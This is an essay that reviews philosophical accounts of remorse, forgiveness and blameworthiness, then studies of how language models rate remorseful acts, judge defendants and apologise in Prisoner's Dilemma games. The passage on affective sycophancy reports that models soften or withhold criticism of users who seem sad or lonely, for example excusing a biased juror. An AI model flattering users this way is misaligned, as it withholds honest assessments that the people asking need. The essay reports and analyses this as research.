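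Hieronymi's solution may make forgiveness come too soon. Carlsson imagines Tom, who cheats on his wife Mary, feels terrible the next morning and apologises. His apology seems to withdraw any claim that it is acceptable to treat her this way, but Mary could reasonably go on blaming him for a long time. Hieronymi's solution also makes the pain of remorse fairly unimportant. Someone who calmly admitted the wrong and promised never to repeat it would withdraw the claim just as well, and their distress would only help to show that they meant it. The pain matters more in the philosopher David Shoemaker's account. He thinks an angry victim is asking the wrongdoer to acknowledge what they did by feeling something of what the victim felt. But this also implies that Mary should stop blaming Tom as soon as he really understands how he hurt her, when he may only have begun to make up for it.

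### Forgiving someone who is not sorry

Gordon Wilson lay in the rubble after the 1987 Enniskillen bombing in Northern Ireland, holding the hand of his dying daughter Marie. By his own account, he forgave the bombers then, before he could know whether they would ever be sorry. Garrard and McNaughton argue in *In Defence of Unconditional Forgiveness* (2003) that such forgiveness is permissible and admirable, though victims usually have no duty to offer it.

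Garrard and McNaughton have to show that forgiving someone without an apology differs from condoning the wrong. The philosopher Richard Swinburne imagines a man who overlooks the murder of his wife because dwelling on it would spoil a party. Garrard and McNaughton agree that this would be appalling, but say that the man has condoned the murder, not forgiven it. Like many of the philosophers mentioned earlier, they think that a victim can forgive and still support punishment, at least if the punishment is not revenge. A victim can also protest against the wrong and insist on compensation. If a friend crashes your car, you can forgive them and still make them pay for the repair. You give up your hostility and any demand that they humble themselves by apologising.

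If this is right, forgiving an unrepentant colleague need not be unjustified in the way Kolnai feared. But you would still need a reason to forgive, and Garrard and McNaughton suggest human solidarity. We share some dreadful tendencies, and most of us could have done something similarly bad if our lives had gone differently. That gives you a reason to care what happens to the colleague, though it doesn't excuse them, since you would have been wrong too. Remorse isn't a condition of this forgiveness, because you and the colleague were alike before they were sorry, but it makes forgiving easier because a colleague who comes to see the theft as you do is easier to recognise as someone like yourself.

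This explains why people can admire Wilson and still find it easier to forgive the remorseful. It works less well as an answer to Hieronymi. If resentment is a protest against the claim that you don't matter, and the colleague still stands by that claim, the weaknesses you share don't remove your reason to protest. Garrard and McNaughton could reply that you can protest without hostility, so forgiving wouldn't require you to stop protesting. The two sides then disagree partly about whether resentment is a protest or a kind of ill will, and remorse matters more if resentment is a protest.

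### Whether guilt already felt reduces blame

So far the remorseful colleague has remained fully blameworthy, even if you or the manager has reason to blame them less. But some philosophers think that feeling guilty can reduce blameworthiness itself. This idea builds on the view, which Carlsson defends in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* (2017), that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty.

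Many philosophers define blameworthiness through other people's resentment or indignation. But you can resent someone silently, and they may not care if you tell them, so your blame need not hurt them. Guilt always hurts, because a painless feeling would not be guilt. Carlsson uses this to explain why we shouldn't blame people for what they couldn't control, because nobody deserves to suffer for that. Portmore, in *Deserving to Suffer*, adds that wrongdoers owe guilt to the people they have wronged, because without it they cannot hold themselves accountable, show those people proper regard and appreciate what they did.

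Carlsson's later paper applies the account to changes in blameworthiness over time. Suppose two colleagues commit equally bad thefts and each deserves, to pick an arbitrary figure, about a month of feeling guilty. After two weeks, one has felt guilty every day and the other has felt nothing. The first has already felt half the guilt they deserve, so they are now less blameworthy than the second, although the thefts remain equally wrong. Apologies and amends also count, and wrongdoers may go on deserving to feel guilty until they offer them. For some terrible wrongs, a lifetime of guilt might not be enough.

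The account explains why Mary can still blame Tom the morning after, since he has only begun to feel the guilt he deserves. But suppose your colleague had said nothing for a year, felt awful throughout and only then confessed. Strangely, the account implies that they would by then have felt much more of the guilt they deserved for the theft than someone who confessed the next day. Carlsson could say that the silence was a second wrong and that the colleague still had a duty to apologise. Even so, many victims would not blame someone less because of suffering that did nothing for them.

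Khoury and Matheson (2018), in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, also think that blameworthiness can fade, but for a different reason. They imagine Leon, a ruthless conquistador who massacres the people of an island at the age of 30 and then drinks from a well that lets him live for centuries. His character changes so gradually that he remains the same person, but by the age of 530 he has the mind of a saint and shares none of the attitudes that led to the massacre. Khoury and Matheson argue that he is no longer blameworthy for it. On this view, deep change in a person reduces their blameworthiness, and remorse and apologies are only evidence of that change.

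Carlsson objects that a wrongdoer could lose the relevant flaw by accident, or take a pill to remove it and escape blame, and still seem blameworthy. Other wrongdoers, like the compulsive offender discussed earlier, feel guilty and try hard to reform but keep the flaw, and they seem less blameworthy than before. If both judgements are right, blameworthiness depends partly on how people respond to what they did, not only on what they are like now.

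Clarke (2025), in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, denies that blameworthiness ever fades. Clarke argues that it makes no sense to say "I was guilty of that theft, but I am no longer guilty of it", and thinks that anyone guilty of a wrong is to blame for it. Clarke also revives Kolnai's puzzle. Remorse, apology and compensation are good reasons to forgive someone, but if they removed the person's blameworthiness, the victim would have nobody to forgive and, in ceasing to blame, would only be correcting a mistake. *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* responds to the puzzle by rejecting the assumption that repentant people must remain blameworthy.

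*Blameworthiness Is Terminable* (Matheson 2024) describes a thief who feels guilty, apologises, pays the victim back, reforms and is reconciled with the victim. Matheson asks what kind of blame could still be appropriate. Demanding more money would be wrong because the thief has paid, and distrust would be wrong because the thief is now trustworthy. Clarke replies that someone else who knows the whole story, but has not yet confronted the thief about it, might still reasonably hold the theft against them.

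Everyone involved accepts that it will always be true that the thief was blameworthy at the time of the theft, and Clarke allows that it might be inappropriate for the reconciled victim to go back to blaming the thief. They disagree only about whether anyone else could appropriately do so. Clarke's example shows at most that one person's reconciliation with the thief doesn't settle the matter for everybody, which is compatible with the thief being less blameworthy than before.

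### What to do about the colleague

These positions differ about what should happen next, but none gives you a reason to think the theft of your analysis was less wrong.

| Position | If the colleague is remorseful | If the colleague is untroubled |
|---|---|---|
| Maslen | The manager should condemn the theft but reduce the penalty | The manager should impose the usual penalty |
| Murphy and Hieronymi | You can forgive without compromising yourself | You have good reason to go on resenting the theft |
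| Garrard and McNaughton | You have a reason to forgive, and it is easier to see | You have the same reason to forgive, but no duty to |
| Carlsson | The colleague becomes less blameworthy as they feel guilty and make amends | The colleague remains fully blameworthy |
| Khoury and Matheson | The colleague is less blameworthy only if they have really changed | The same |
| Clarke | The colleague is as blameworthy as ever, but you may have good reason to forgive | The colleague is as blameworthy as ever |

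The positions also differ on how soon remorse should matter. If the colleague breaks down and apologises the day after the theft, on Hieronymi's account you can forgive them that afternoon, and on Maslen's the manager already has a reason to be lenient. On Carlsson's account, one day of guilt is only a small part of what the colleague deserves to feel, and Khoury and Matheson would doubt that anyone changes so deeply overnight. You could therefore believe the apology and still reasonably blame the colleague a week later.

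## How language models rate acts done with remorse

Language models have rated acts as more acceptable when the person doing them feels remorse, although none of the philosophers discussed so far argues that remorse makes an act less wrong. Saim and Jiang report these ratings in their July 2026 study, which also contains the claim about remorse and forgiveness. They tested how twelve emotions changed seven models' ratings and concluded that the models seem to have learned to treat remorse as a mitigating factor.

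### How the study added emotions

Most of the situations came from Social-Chem-101, a dataset of everyday situations with rules of thumb about how to behave. Saim and Jiang used only those taken from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The dataset scores each behaviour from 0 to 4 by how widely people are likely to agree about it. The main analysis covered 4,678 contested situations, which scored below 3, and a separate analysis covered those that scored 3 or more.

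The study also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves or is entitled to, taken from a benchmark called ETHICS. The claims come in groups of four that differ by only a few words. In one group, the narrator feels justified in expecting a boyfriend to take them to dinner. This is labelled reasonable when the reason is the couple's anniversary or the narrator's birthday, and unreasonable when the reason is that his brother has died or that the narrator has cheated on him.

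GPT-5.1 then chose one positive and one negative emotion for each situation. The positive emotions were compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief, and the negative ones were anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness. All four versions of a desert claim received the same pair. GPT-5.1 added each emotion using whichever of four templates sounded most natural. Three templates produce openings such as "Feeling remorse, I", "Out of remorse, I" and "In my remorse, I", and the fourth uses an adverb such as "angrily".

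One original situation was about buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. The altered versions began "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". The instructions did not allow GPT-5.1 to add a reason for the emotion.

Seven models, including GPT-5.1 itself, rated every version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Saim and Jiang measured the effect of an emotion by subtracting the rating of the original from the rating of the altered version. If a model rated the original puppy purchase 4 and the version with remorse 5, the effect of remorse would be +1.

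### The general pattern

The table gives the average change in rating when GPT-5.1 added a positive or a negative emotion.

| Model | Contested situations: positive | Contested situations: negative | Desert claims: positive | Desert claims: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +0.76 | −1.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.15 | −0.42 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +0.90 | −1.09 |
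| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +0.79 | −0.10 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.22 | −0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.74 | −0.13 |

Positive emotions raised the average rating in every model except Gemini-3-Flash. Negative emotions lowered the average for desert claims in all seven models, and for contested situations in five of them. Ratings from the two smallest models, with about 8 billion parameters each, generally changed most. With negative emotions, Llama-3.1-8B's rating changed by three points or more in over 20 per cent of the contested situations.

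Saim and Jiang also report that emotions reversed moral judgements in up to 20 per cent of cases, a figure that comes from the desert claims. Suppose a model's ratings average 5.5 for the two reasonable versions of a claim and 3.0 for the two unreasonable versions. If the averages become 4.0 and 4.5 after GPT-5.1 adds an emotion, the judgement has reversed. This happened in 3 to 20 per cent of the groups, depending on the model and on whether the emotion was positive or negative.

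Some of these reversals may be corrections, because the formula counts any change of order, including a change from the wrong order to the right one. Models can also give different answers when they rate the same text twice, and the study did not measure how many reversals would happen without any emotion.

The same problem affects another of the study's measures, how often the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims shrank. It shrank in 18 to 58 per cent of groups, but a gap that changed at random would shrink about half the time, so these figures are weak evidence that emotions blur moral distinctions.

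### Remorse as an exception

Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion, an effect Saim and Jiang call paradoxical. In the situations where people broadly agree, it raised the average rating by 1.79 points for Qwen-3-30B and by 0.76 for Llama-3.3-70B.

This is paradoxical only if you expect an act to seem better when it comes with a pleasant feeling and worse when it comes with an unpleasant one. Saim and Jiang base that expectation on affect-as-information theory, which says that people use feelings as evidence in their judgments. But the theory is mainly about the feelings of the person judging, and here the feelings are the narrator's. An onlooker has no obvious reason to approve of an act because the person who did it enjoyed it. In the research on killers mentioned earlier, enjoying the killing made people think worse of the killer.

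Two positive emotions, relief and pride, also went against the expected pattern, lowering Gemini-3-Flash's ratings by 0.44 and 0.38 points in situations where people broadly agree. Like remorse, they can show what narrators think of their own behaviour. Someone who is proud of a questionable act seems to approve of it, unlike someone who feels remorse.

Remorse had a less favourable effect on ratings of desert claims. Most models rated unreasonable claims about the same or slightly lower when the narrator felt remorse, although GPT-OSS-20B rated them 1.70 points higher. Anger, disgust and embarrassment typically lowered ratings of unreasonable claims by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Remorse affected ratings of reasonable claims less than any other negative emotion did, and it raised the ratings given by GPT-5.1 (+0.15) and GPT-OSS-20B (+0.53).

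Remorse may have done little to improve ratings of unreasonable claims because it is inconsistent with making them. Someone who feels remorse about cheating on their boyfriend is unlikely to say in the same sentence that they are justified in expecting him to buy them dinner. A model could reasonably treat this remorse as insincere, much as participants doubted that Choi's chairman felt guilty when he repeated his decision.

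### Estimating the effect on contested situations

Saim and Jiang write that remorse substantially raised ratings in contested situations too, but their text does not say by how much. They do give each model's average change for all negative emotions and its average with remorse left out. If remorse makes up a share *p* of the negative cases, then

average for remorse = (average for all − (1 − *p*) × average without remorse) ÷ *p*

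For Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was −0.52 for all negative emotions and −0.98 without remorse. If GPT-5.1 chose all six negative emotions equally often, *p* is 1/6 and the average for remorse is

(−0.52 − 5/6 × −0.98) ÷ 1/6 ≈ +1.78

The table gives the same estimate for each model, along with estimates for larger values of *p*.

| Model | Negative emotions without remorse | Remorse if *p* = 1/6 | Remorse if *p* = 1/4 | Remorse if *p* = 1/3 |
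|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.98 | +1.78 | +0.86 | +0.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.68 | +0.70 | +0.24 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-3-8B | −1.46 | +0.40 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| Qwen-3-30B | −0.38 | +2.80 | +1.74 | +1.21 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.37 | +0.83 | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.47 | +0.91 | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.04 | +0.92 | +0.60 | +0.44 |

The estimates for remorse are inferences, not results from the study, and they depend heavily on *p*. Saim and Jiang write that each emotion "is employed uniformly", which suggests equal shares. But they also write that GPT-5.1 chose the emotions that best suited each situation, which would produce equal shares only by coincidence. Because they released the altered sentences, anyone could count how many contain remorse and use that count instead of a guess.

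The situations where people broadly agree provide a rough check. If remorse had the same effect in contested situations as in those, *p* would be about 0.24 based on the figures for Qwen-3-30B, close to 1/4, and about 0.16 based on those for Llama-3.3-70B, slightly below 1/6. However, the effects may not be equal.

Leaving out remorse lowers the average for all seven models, whatever *p* is, so they all responded more favourably to remorse than to the other negative emotions taken together. Remorse must also have raised the ratings from Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B above those they gave the original situations, because their averages are positive with remorse included and negative without it. The table alone doesn't show whether it did so for the other five models.

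Saim and Jiang describe GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash as nearly immune to the emotions, but these estimates suggest that the averages may combine larger effects that partly cancel out. Negative emotions lowered GPT-5.1's ratings by 0.24 points on average. If *p* is 1/6, remorse raised them by 0.91 points and the other negative emotions lowered them by 0.47.

### What the human annotators did

For comparison, four people rated 100 of the situations in all three versions. These are their average changes from the original:

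| Annotator | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| Average | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Only the first annotator followed the pattern of higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ratings for negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that the models differ from human judgement, which does not shift systematically in this way.

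Remorse affected people as well as models, raising the average ratings of all four annotators. Saim and Jiang acknowledge this in an appendix and suggest that the effect of remorse may reflect how people actually think about morality. The gap they found is in how people and models respond to emotions overall. Anger, for example, consistently lowered the models' ratings, but its effect on the annotators' ratings ranged from a drop of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6.

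There were too few annotators to firmly establish either the gap or the agreement about remorse. Without the fourth annotator, the average change for negative emotions would have been only +0.04. If one situation in six contained remorse, each annotator rated only about 17 remorseful versions. Three of the four gave higher ratings with negative emotions in general, so their higher ratings for remorse may not be specific to it. The first annotator's ratings are more informative because they fell with negative emotions overall but rose with remorse.

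Schwartz and Inbar found a different result for a similar case in much larger human samples. When a person who did something wrong, such as littering, disapproved of the behaviour, participants judged the act slightly more wrong but the person's character better. Participants judged the behaviour and the character separately, while the four annotators had only one scale. Any annotators who thought better of a remorseful narrator could express it only by rating the act as more acceptable.

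### Whether the models treat remorse as mitigating

The models used the same single scale, which makes their ratings hard to interpret. A mitigating factor does not change how wrong an act is, so if the models had treated remorse only as a mitigating factor, their ratings of the act would not have changed. Saim and Jiang did not ask the models how much to blame the narrator or whether a victim should forgive the narrator, so a higher acceptability rating does not show that a model would recommend forgiveness.

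The models may have rated the act as less wrong, or they may have used the scale to credit the narrator for having a conscience. The main text describes the top of the scale as "entirely acceptable or praiseworthy", and praise often goes to people as well as acts.

Still, the contrast between remorse and the other emotions supports part of Saim and Jiang's explanation. If models lowered their ratings whenever a narrator felt bad, remorse would lower them too. Embarrassment lowered ratings of unreasonable desert claims, whereas remorse made little difference for most models. Both emotions involve feeling bad about oneself, but an embarrassed person need not accept that they did wrong. You would expect these results if the models' ratings depend partly on whether the narrator acknowledges a wrong.

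It is plausible that the models learned this tendency from human writing, since people often write about remorse and leniency together, but Saim and Jiang did not examine the training text. Companies also train models further to give answers that people approve of, which could have produced or strengthened the tendency.

Some of the higher ratings may come from what the sentences imply about the act. The narrator feels remorse while buying the puppy, so a model could infer that they are buying it reluctantly and for a good reason. The template "Out of remorse" can change the meaning even more. If a colleague wrote "Out of remorse, I told the department whose analysis it was", the remorse would be about having stolen the analysis, and telling the department would be a way of making amends. Saim and Jiang intended to study emotions that are not directly tied to the act, but this template makes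 the emotion the motive.

The altered sentences could also differ from the originals in more than emotion. The original description of the puppy purchase was a fragment beginning with "buying", while both altered versions were complete sentences that gave the emotion first and then continued with "I am buying". A better baseline would have been "I am buying a purebred puppy". This problem affects comparisons between remorse and the original more than comparisons between remorse and anger.

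### How the choice of emotions could produce the result

GPT-5.1 chose the emotions for each situation, so the situations given remorse may have differed from those given anger or fear. It was instructed to pick a pair that would create a strong moral contrast and be plausible for the narrator. Remorse is most plausible when someone is doing something questionable, and such acts probably started with low ratings, which have more room to rise than to fall.

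Suppose that any negative emotion moves a model's rating halfway towards 3. An act that started at 2 would rise to 2.5, and one that started at 5 would fall to 4. If GPT-5.1 assigned remorse to the first act and anger to the second, remorse would seem to raise ratings and anger to lower them, even though both emotions had the same effect. Comparing the original ratings of the situations that received each emotion would help show whether this happened.

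The desert claims reduce this problem but do not remove it. All four versions of a claim received the same emotions, so remorse appeared with both reasonable and unreasonable claims, but GPT-5.1 still selected which groups received remorse. Assigning remorse at random would solve the problem, but some sentences would sound strange, and researchers would have to remove those without looking at the ratings.

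### Sympathy for an unhappy narrator

A model might also go easier on a remorseful narrator because the narrator is unhappy, whether or not they admit to doing wrong. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that models soften their criticism of unhappy users. The study gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Each model first evaluated the narrator as a third party and then replied to the same post as if the user had written it.

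In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet and pressured the other jurors in deliberations. The defendant received an 18-year sentence. When a model evaluated the narrator as an outside observer, it called the juror's conduct highly unethical. When the post came from a user, the model mentioned more gently that jurors should be impartial. When it was also told that the user had been feeling sad lately, it described their satisfaction as understandable.

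Across the posts, models withheld between 28 and 46 per cent of their critical judgements when they replied to the user directly. A note that the user had been lonely raised this rate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3.

Li and colleagues did not test remorse, and sympathy alone would not explain Saim and Jiang's results. Sad and frightened narrators are unhappy too, but negative emotions other than remorse lowered the average ratings given by all seven models in contested situations. Saim and Jiang also asked for ratings instead of replies to a user, so there was less reason for tact. Sympathy might still add to the effect of remorse, particularly when people tell a chatbot what they did and how bad they feel.

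### When admitting guilt increases blame

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), another study of posts from the same forum, suggests the opposite. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit 2,939 posts without changing the events. One type of edit added an expression of guilt, such as "I feel like I messed up here". GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

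Adding guilt to the narrator's post changed 10.5 per cent of the models' verdicts. The models also changed their verdicts about 8 per cent of the time when they judged an unchanged post again, so the guilt edit may have had only a small effect. Like the guilt edit, two other edits were meant to increase the narrator's blame. One said that friends disapproved, and the other said that the narrator had behaved this way before. Across the three edits, 1,931 verdicts changed from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 601 changed the other way. These totals do not show how much guilt contributed, and the friends' disapproval had the largest effect of the three.

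Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as an honest disclosure that justifies more blame. This could be compatible with Saim and Jiang's result, because the two studies tested different things. The forum posts describe conflicts in which it is often unclear who is at fault, so narrators who say they messed up give evidence against themselves. Saim and Jiang's situations are one sentence long, and the models rated only how acceptable the act was. Similarly, in the courtroom experiments, remorse could count as an admission before a verdict and as a reason for leniency afterwards.

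An edit in which narrators said they did not think they had done anything wrong also raised the share of verdicts that blamed only them, by 1.9 percentage points. Models may therefore blame narrators more whether they accept or deny fault.

### The effect of the rating prompt

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that models' verdicts depend on how researchers ask for them. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into a separate system message changed 22.5 per cent. When the models received only the post, with no instruction to judge it, the share of responses that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent.

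Saim and Jiang's paper describes the rating procedure in two ways, and the difference matters for its results. According to the main text, the models rated each situation independently. According to the appendix, the model received the original and both emotional versions in a single prompt, with instructions to rate each one independently, write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original, and consider how much the emotions changed the act's acceptability.

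If the appendix is right, the models were shown the versions together, which revealed what the researchers were varying. When a model is shown a joyful puppy buyer beside a remorseful one and asked what difference the emotions make, it may give the conventional answer that remorse is to the buyer's credit. The remorse might not have affected its answer if it had been shown only one version. The comparison with a joyful or relieved narrator could also make the remorseful one look better.

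The prompt cannot easily explain why remorse had a different effect from anger or sadness, since all the emotions appeared in the same kind of prompt. But it could have made the effect of remorse much larger than it would be when someone tells a chatbot what they did and asks for its opinion.

### Testing newer models

The newest models in Saim and Jiang's study, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, date from 2025, and the study included none of Anthropic's Claude models. Later work suggests that the direction of the effect varies between models. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used models as simulated jurors and found that remorse reduced severity in a sizeable minority of them, made no difference in half, and increased it in Grok and a few GPT models.

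A new experiment could assign emotions to situations at random and show each version in a separate conversation. It could also place the remorse after the act, as in "I bought a purebred puppy, and now I feel remorse". Comparing this with "I bought a purebred puppy, and now I think that was wrong" could separate the effect of distress from that of acknowledgement. Asking separately about the act, the buyer's character and how much blame the buyer deserves would show which of these judgements had changed.

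## Remorse and apology when models act as judges or players

The models in Saim and Jiang's study rated acts as more acceptable when the person who did them was remorseful, but a model can do that and still make the same decision about the person. People who ask models to judge conduct usually want a decision, such as whether someone is guilty, how much they should pay or whether to trust them again. Researchers have had models act as judge, juror, offender and victim, but few have varied remorse while keeping everything else the same.

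### A simulated bail hearing

Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, describe an early system in which language models propose what might affect a social situation, act it out and measure the results. In one experiment, models played the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer and defendant in a bail hearing over a $50,000 tax fraud. The system varied the defendant's previous convictions (0 to 12), the number of cases the judge had already heard that day (0 to 23) and how much remorse the defendant was supposed to express (five levels, from none to extreme).

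Average bail over 243 hearings was $54,429. The ranges in the table come from the published standard errors.

| Change | Average effect on bail | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One more previous conviction | +$522 | +$117 to +$926 |
| One more case already heard | −$75 | −$289 to +$140 |
| One more step of remorse | −$1,153 | −$2,336 to +$29 |

Previous convictions reliably raised bail. The result for remorse just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). If remorse had no effect, an estimate this far from zero would turn up about six times in 100. By this estimate, going from no remorse to extreme remorse would lower bail by about $4,600, as much as having nine fewer convictions, but the true effect could plausibly be twice that or zero.

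In a second analysis that included interactions among the three factors, even previous convictions no longer had a significant effect. The only significant result was that remorse lowered bail more when the judge had heard more cases (p = 0.047). The analysis produced several estimates, so one could easily fall just below 0.05 by chance.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because courts set bail mainly to make sure the defendant returns for trial. A judge might set lower bail for remorseful defendants because they seem less likely to flee, without condemning the fraud any less.

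In the same paper, Manning and colleagues had a model predict 12 effects from this simulation and three others. Its predictions were on average 13.2 times too large, which is a reason to run the experiment rather than ask a model what effect remorse would have.

### Models as jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, the study in which remorse had mixed effects on simulated jurors, is much larger. Twenty models each played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics. They decided 500 invented criminal cases with and without a statement from the defendant, making 432,000 decisions. The defendants had plausible defences, and their statements combined justifications, appeals for sympathy and remorse. A legal expert scored each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crimes).

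Between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts stayed the same after the statement, depending on the model. The average verdict became harsher in 15 of the 20 models, including all three Claude models. The changes ranged from 0.55 points milder for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3.

Twelve Americans without legal training also judged 25 of the cases. The statement softened 13 per cent of their verdicts and hardened 17 per cent. Their verdicts tended to be harsher after more remorseful statements and milder after more emotionally powerful ones. Their most common explanation for a harsher verdict was that they took the remorse as evidence of guilt. A model that responds to remorse with a harsher verdict may therefore be closer to human jurors than one that responds with a milder verdict, at least before guilt has been decided.

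Twelve people are too few to establish this, and the study did not assign remorse at random. GPT-5.4 wrote the statements, and the expert then rated how remorseful each one was. If GPT-5.4 wrote more remorseful statements for defendants with weaker excuses, the weaker excuses could explain the harsher verdicts.

A further analysis suggests that remorse alone backfires but that it helps when the statement is also emotionally powerful. As the formula is written, though, the estimate for remorse alone applies to a statement with an emotional strength of zero, which no statement could have because the expert's scale started at 1.

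### A judge who ignores sympathy

Models can also ignore a defendant's attitude when human judges don't. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges a fictional appeal by a general who had supplied an army that committed war crimes. The only question was whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at those crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the general was sympathetic and whether a weak precedent supported him.

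The rates at which judges upheld the two generals' convictions differed by 45 per cent, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more. When Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, the model instead followed the precedent and was unaffected by sympathy, much like law students who had taken part in the same experiment.

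The study's *Online Appendix* shows that the generals differed partly in the regret they expressed. The sympathetic one expressed "deep regret at all bloodshed" but denied responsibility for the crimes. The other said his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. But the first was also a Croat who had helped lead a reconciliation commission, and the second was a Serb who chaired a nationalist-sounding party, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of regret. The first general's regret was also not remorse, since he did not accept that he had done wrong.

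Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, the model dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant even when they told it to consider it.

Posner offered a possible explanation in an April 2026 lecture (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). He said that models learn the "official story" of the law from written opinions, which may leave out what really moved the judges. The original experiment fits this explanation, since Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendants' characteristics. One judge in the appendix, who upheld the sympathetic general's conviction, did refer to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over", but only to dismiss it.

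Posner suggested that such strict rule-following may be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. In this appeal, however, the general's feelings were irrelevant to the legal question, so GPT-4o had a good reason to ignore them. A model that ignored an offender's remorse when sentencing in England would be leaving out a recognised mitigating factor.

### Sentencing tasks from Chinese courts

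Researchers working with Chinese cases have built systems that apply formal grounds for leniency, several of which often accompany remorse. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a man called Deng, who defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan, admitted his guilt and obtained the victim's forgiveness. The system retrieved a guideline that allows a court to reduce the starting sentence by up to 40 per cent when the offender has compensated the victim and been forgiven. It then took into account Deng's remorse, the harm he had done and his culpability. Under that guideline, a sincere apology could reduce punishment by persuading the victim to forgive, even if it doesn't move the judge.

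These systems also have to avoid crediting the same behaviour twice. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) reports legal practitioners' view that an offender who surrenders voluntarily should not receive separate credit for then pleading guilty in court. A court can verify both of these acts but has to infer whether the offender feels remorse.

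Noticing a ground for leniency is easier than deciding how much it should count. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) describes a driver who caused a fatal accident, surrendered, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. A model recognised the surrender but treated the grounds for leniency as reasons for a lighter sentence and recommended prosecution. Human prosecutors thought the same facts justified dropping the case.

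*ChJGBench* (2026), which evaluates court judgments written by models, includes a test of whether a judgment recognises at least one ground for leniency, such as remorse, surrender, confession, compensation or the victim's forgiveness. A judgment could therefore pass by mentioning a confession while overlooking remorse. None of these tasks compares otherwise identical offenders with and without remorse, so they don't show how many months a model would take off a sentence for remorse.

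Models seem to be more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence, and the models' sentences varied significantly less. But if a model consistently gave remorse too much weight, a court that relied on it would repeat the mistake in every case.

### Apologies between copies of the same model

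Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied models as offenders and victims. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In this game, two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. These are the penalties in the standard version, where lower is better:

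| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | You 10, other player 0 |
| You defect | You 0, other player 10 | 6 each |

A mild version raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8. A harsh version did the same and raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

The researchers told the models how the first round had ended instead of having them play it. Each player then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. Each player saw the other's decision and any message before choosing whether to cooperate in the next round.

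The study produced 8,640 records of this kind. In 7,680 of them, the researchers also described an earlier round and said who had apologised after it. In a separate set of 480, a player who apologised could offer compensation by taking on some of the other player's penalty points.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. When the researchers described an earlier round, both models apologised at least 95 percentage points more often after exploiting the other player than after being exploited. The difference was only 14 points for Claude, and Mistral apologised 11 points less often after exploiting the other player.

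Claude sometimes apologised after both players had cooperated, although it had no wrong to acknowledge. In the first experiment it did so only in the harsh version, where each player lost 5 points even when both cooperated, so it may have been expressing regret about a poor result. It may also have misread the game. The prompts called cooperation "Option B" and defection "Option A", and in one message Claude suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA".

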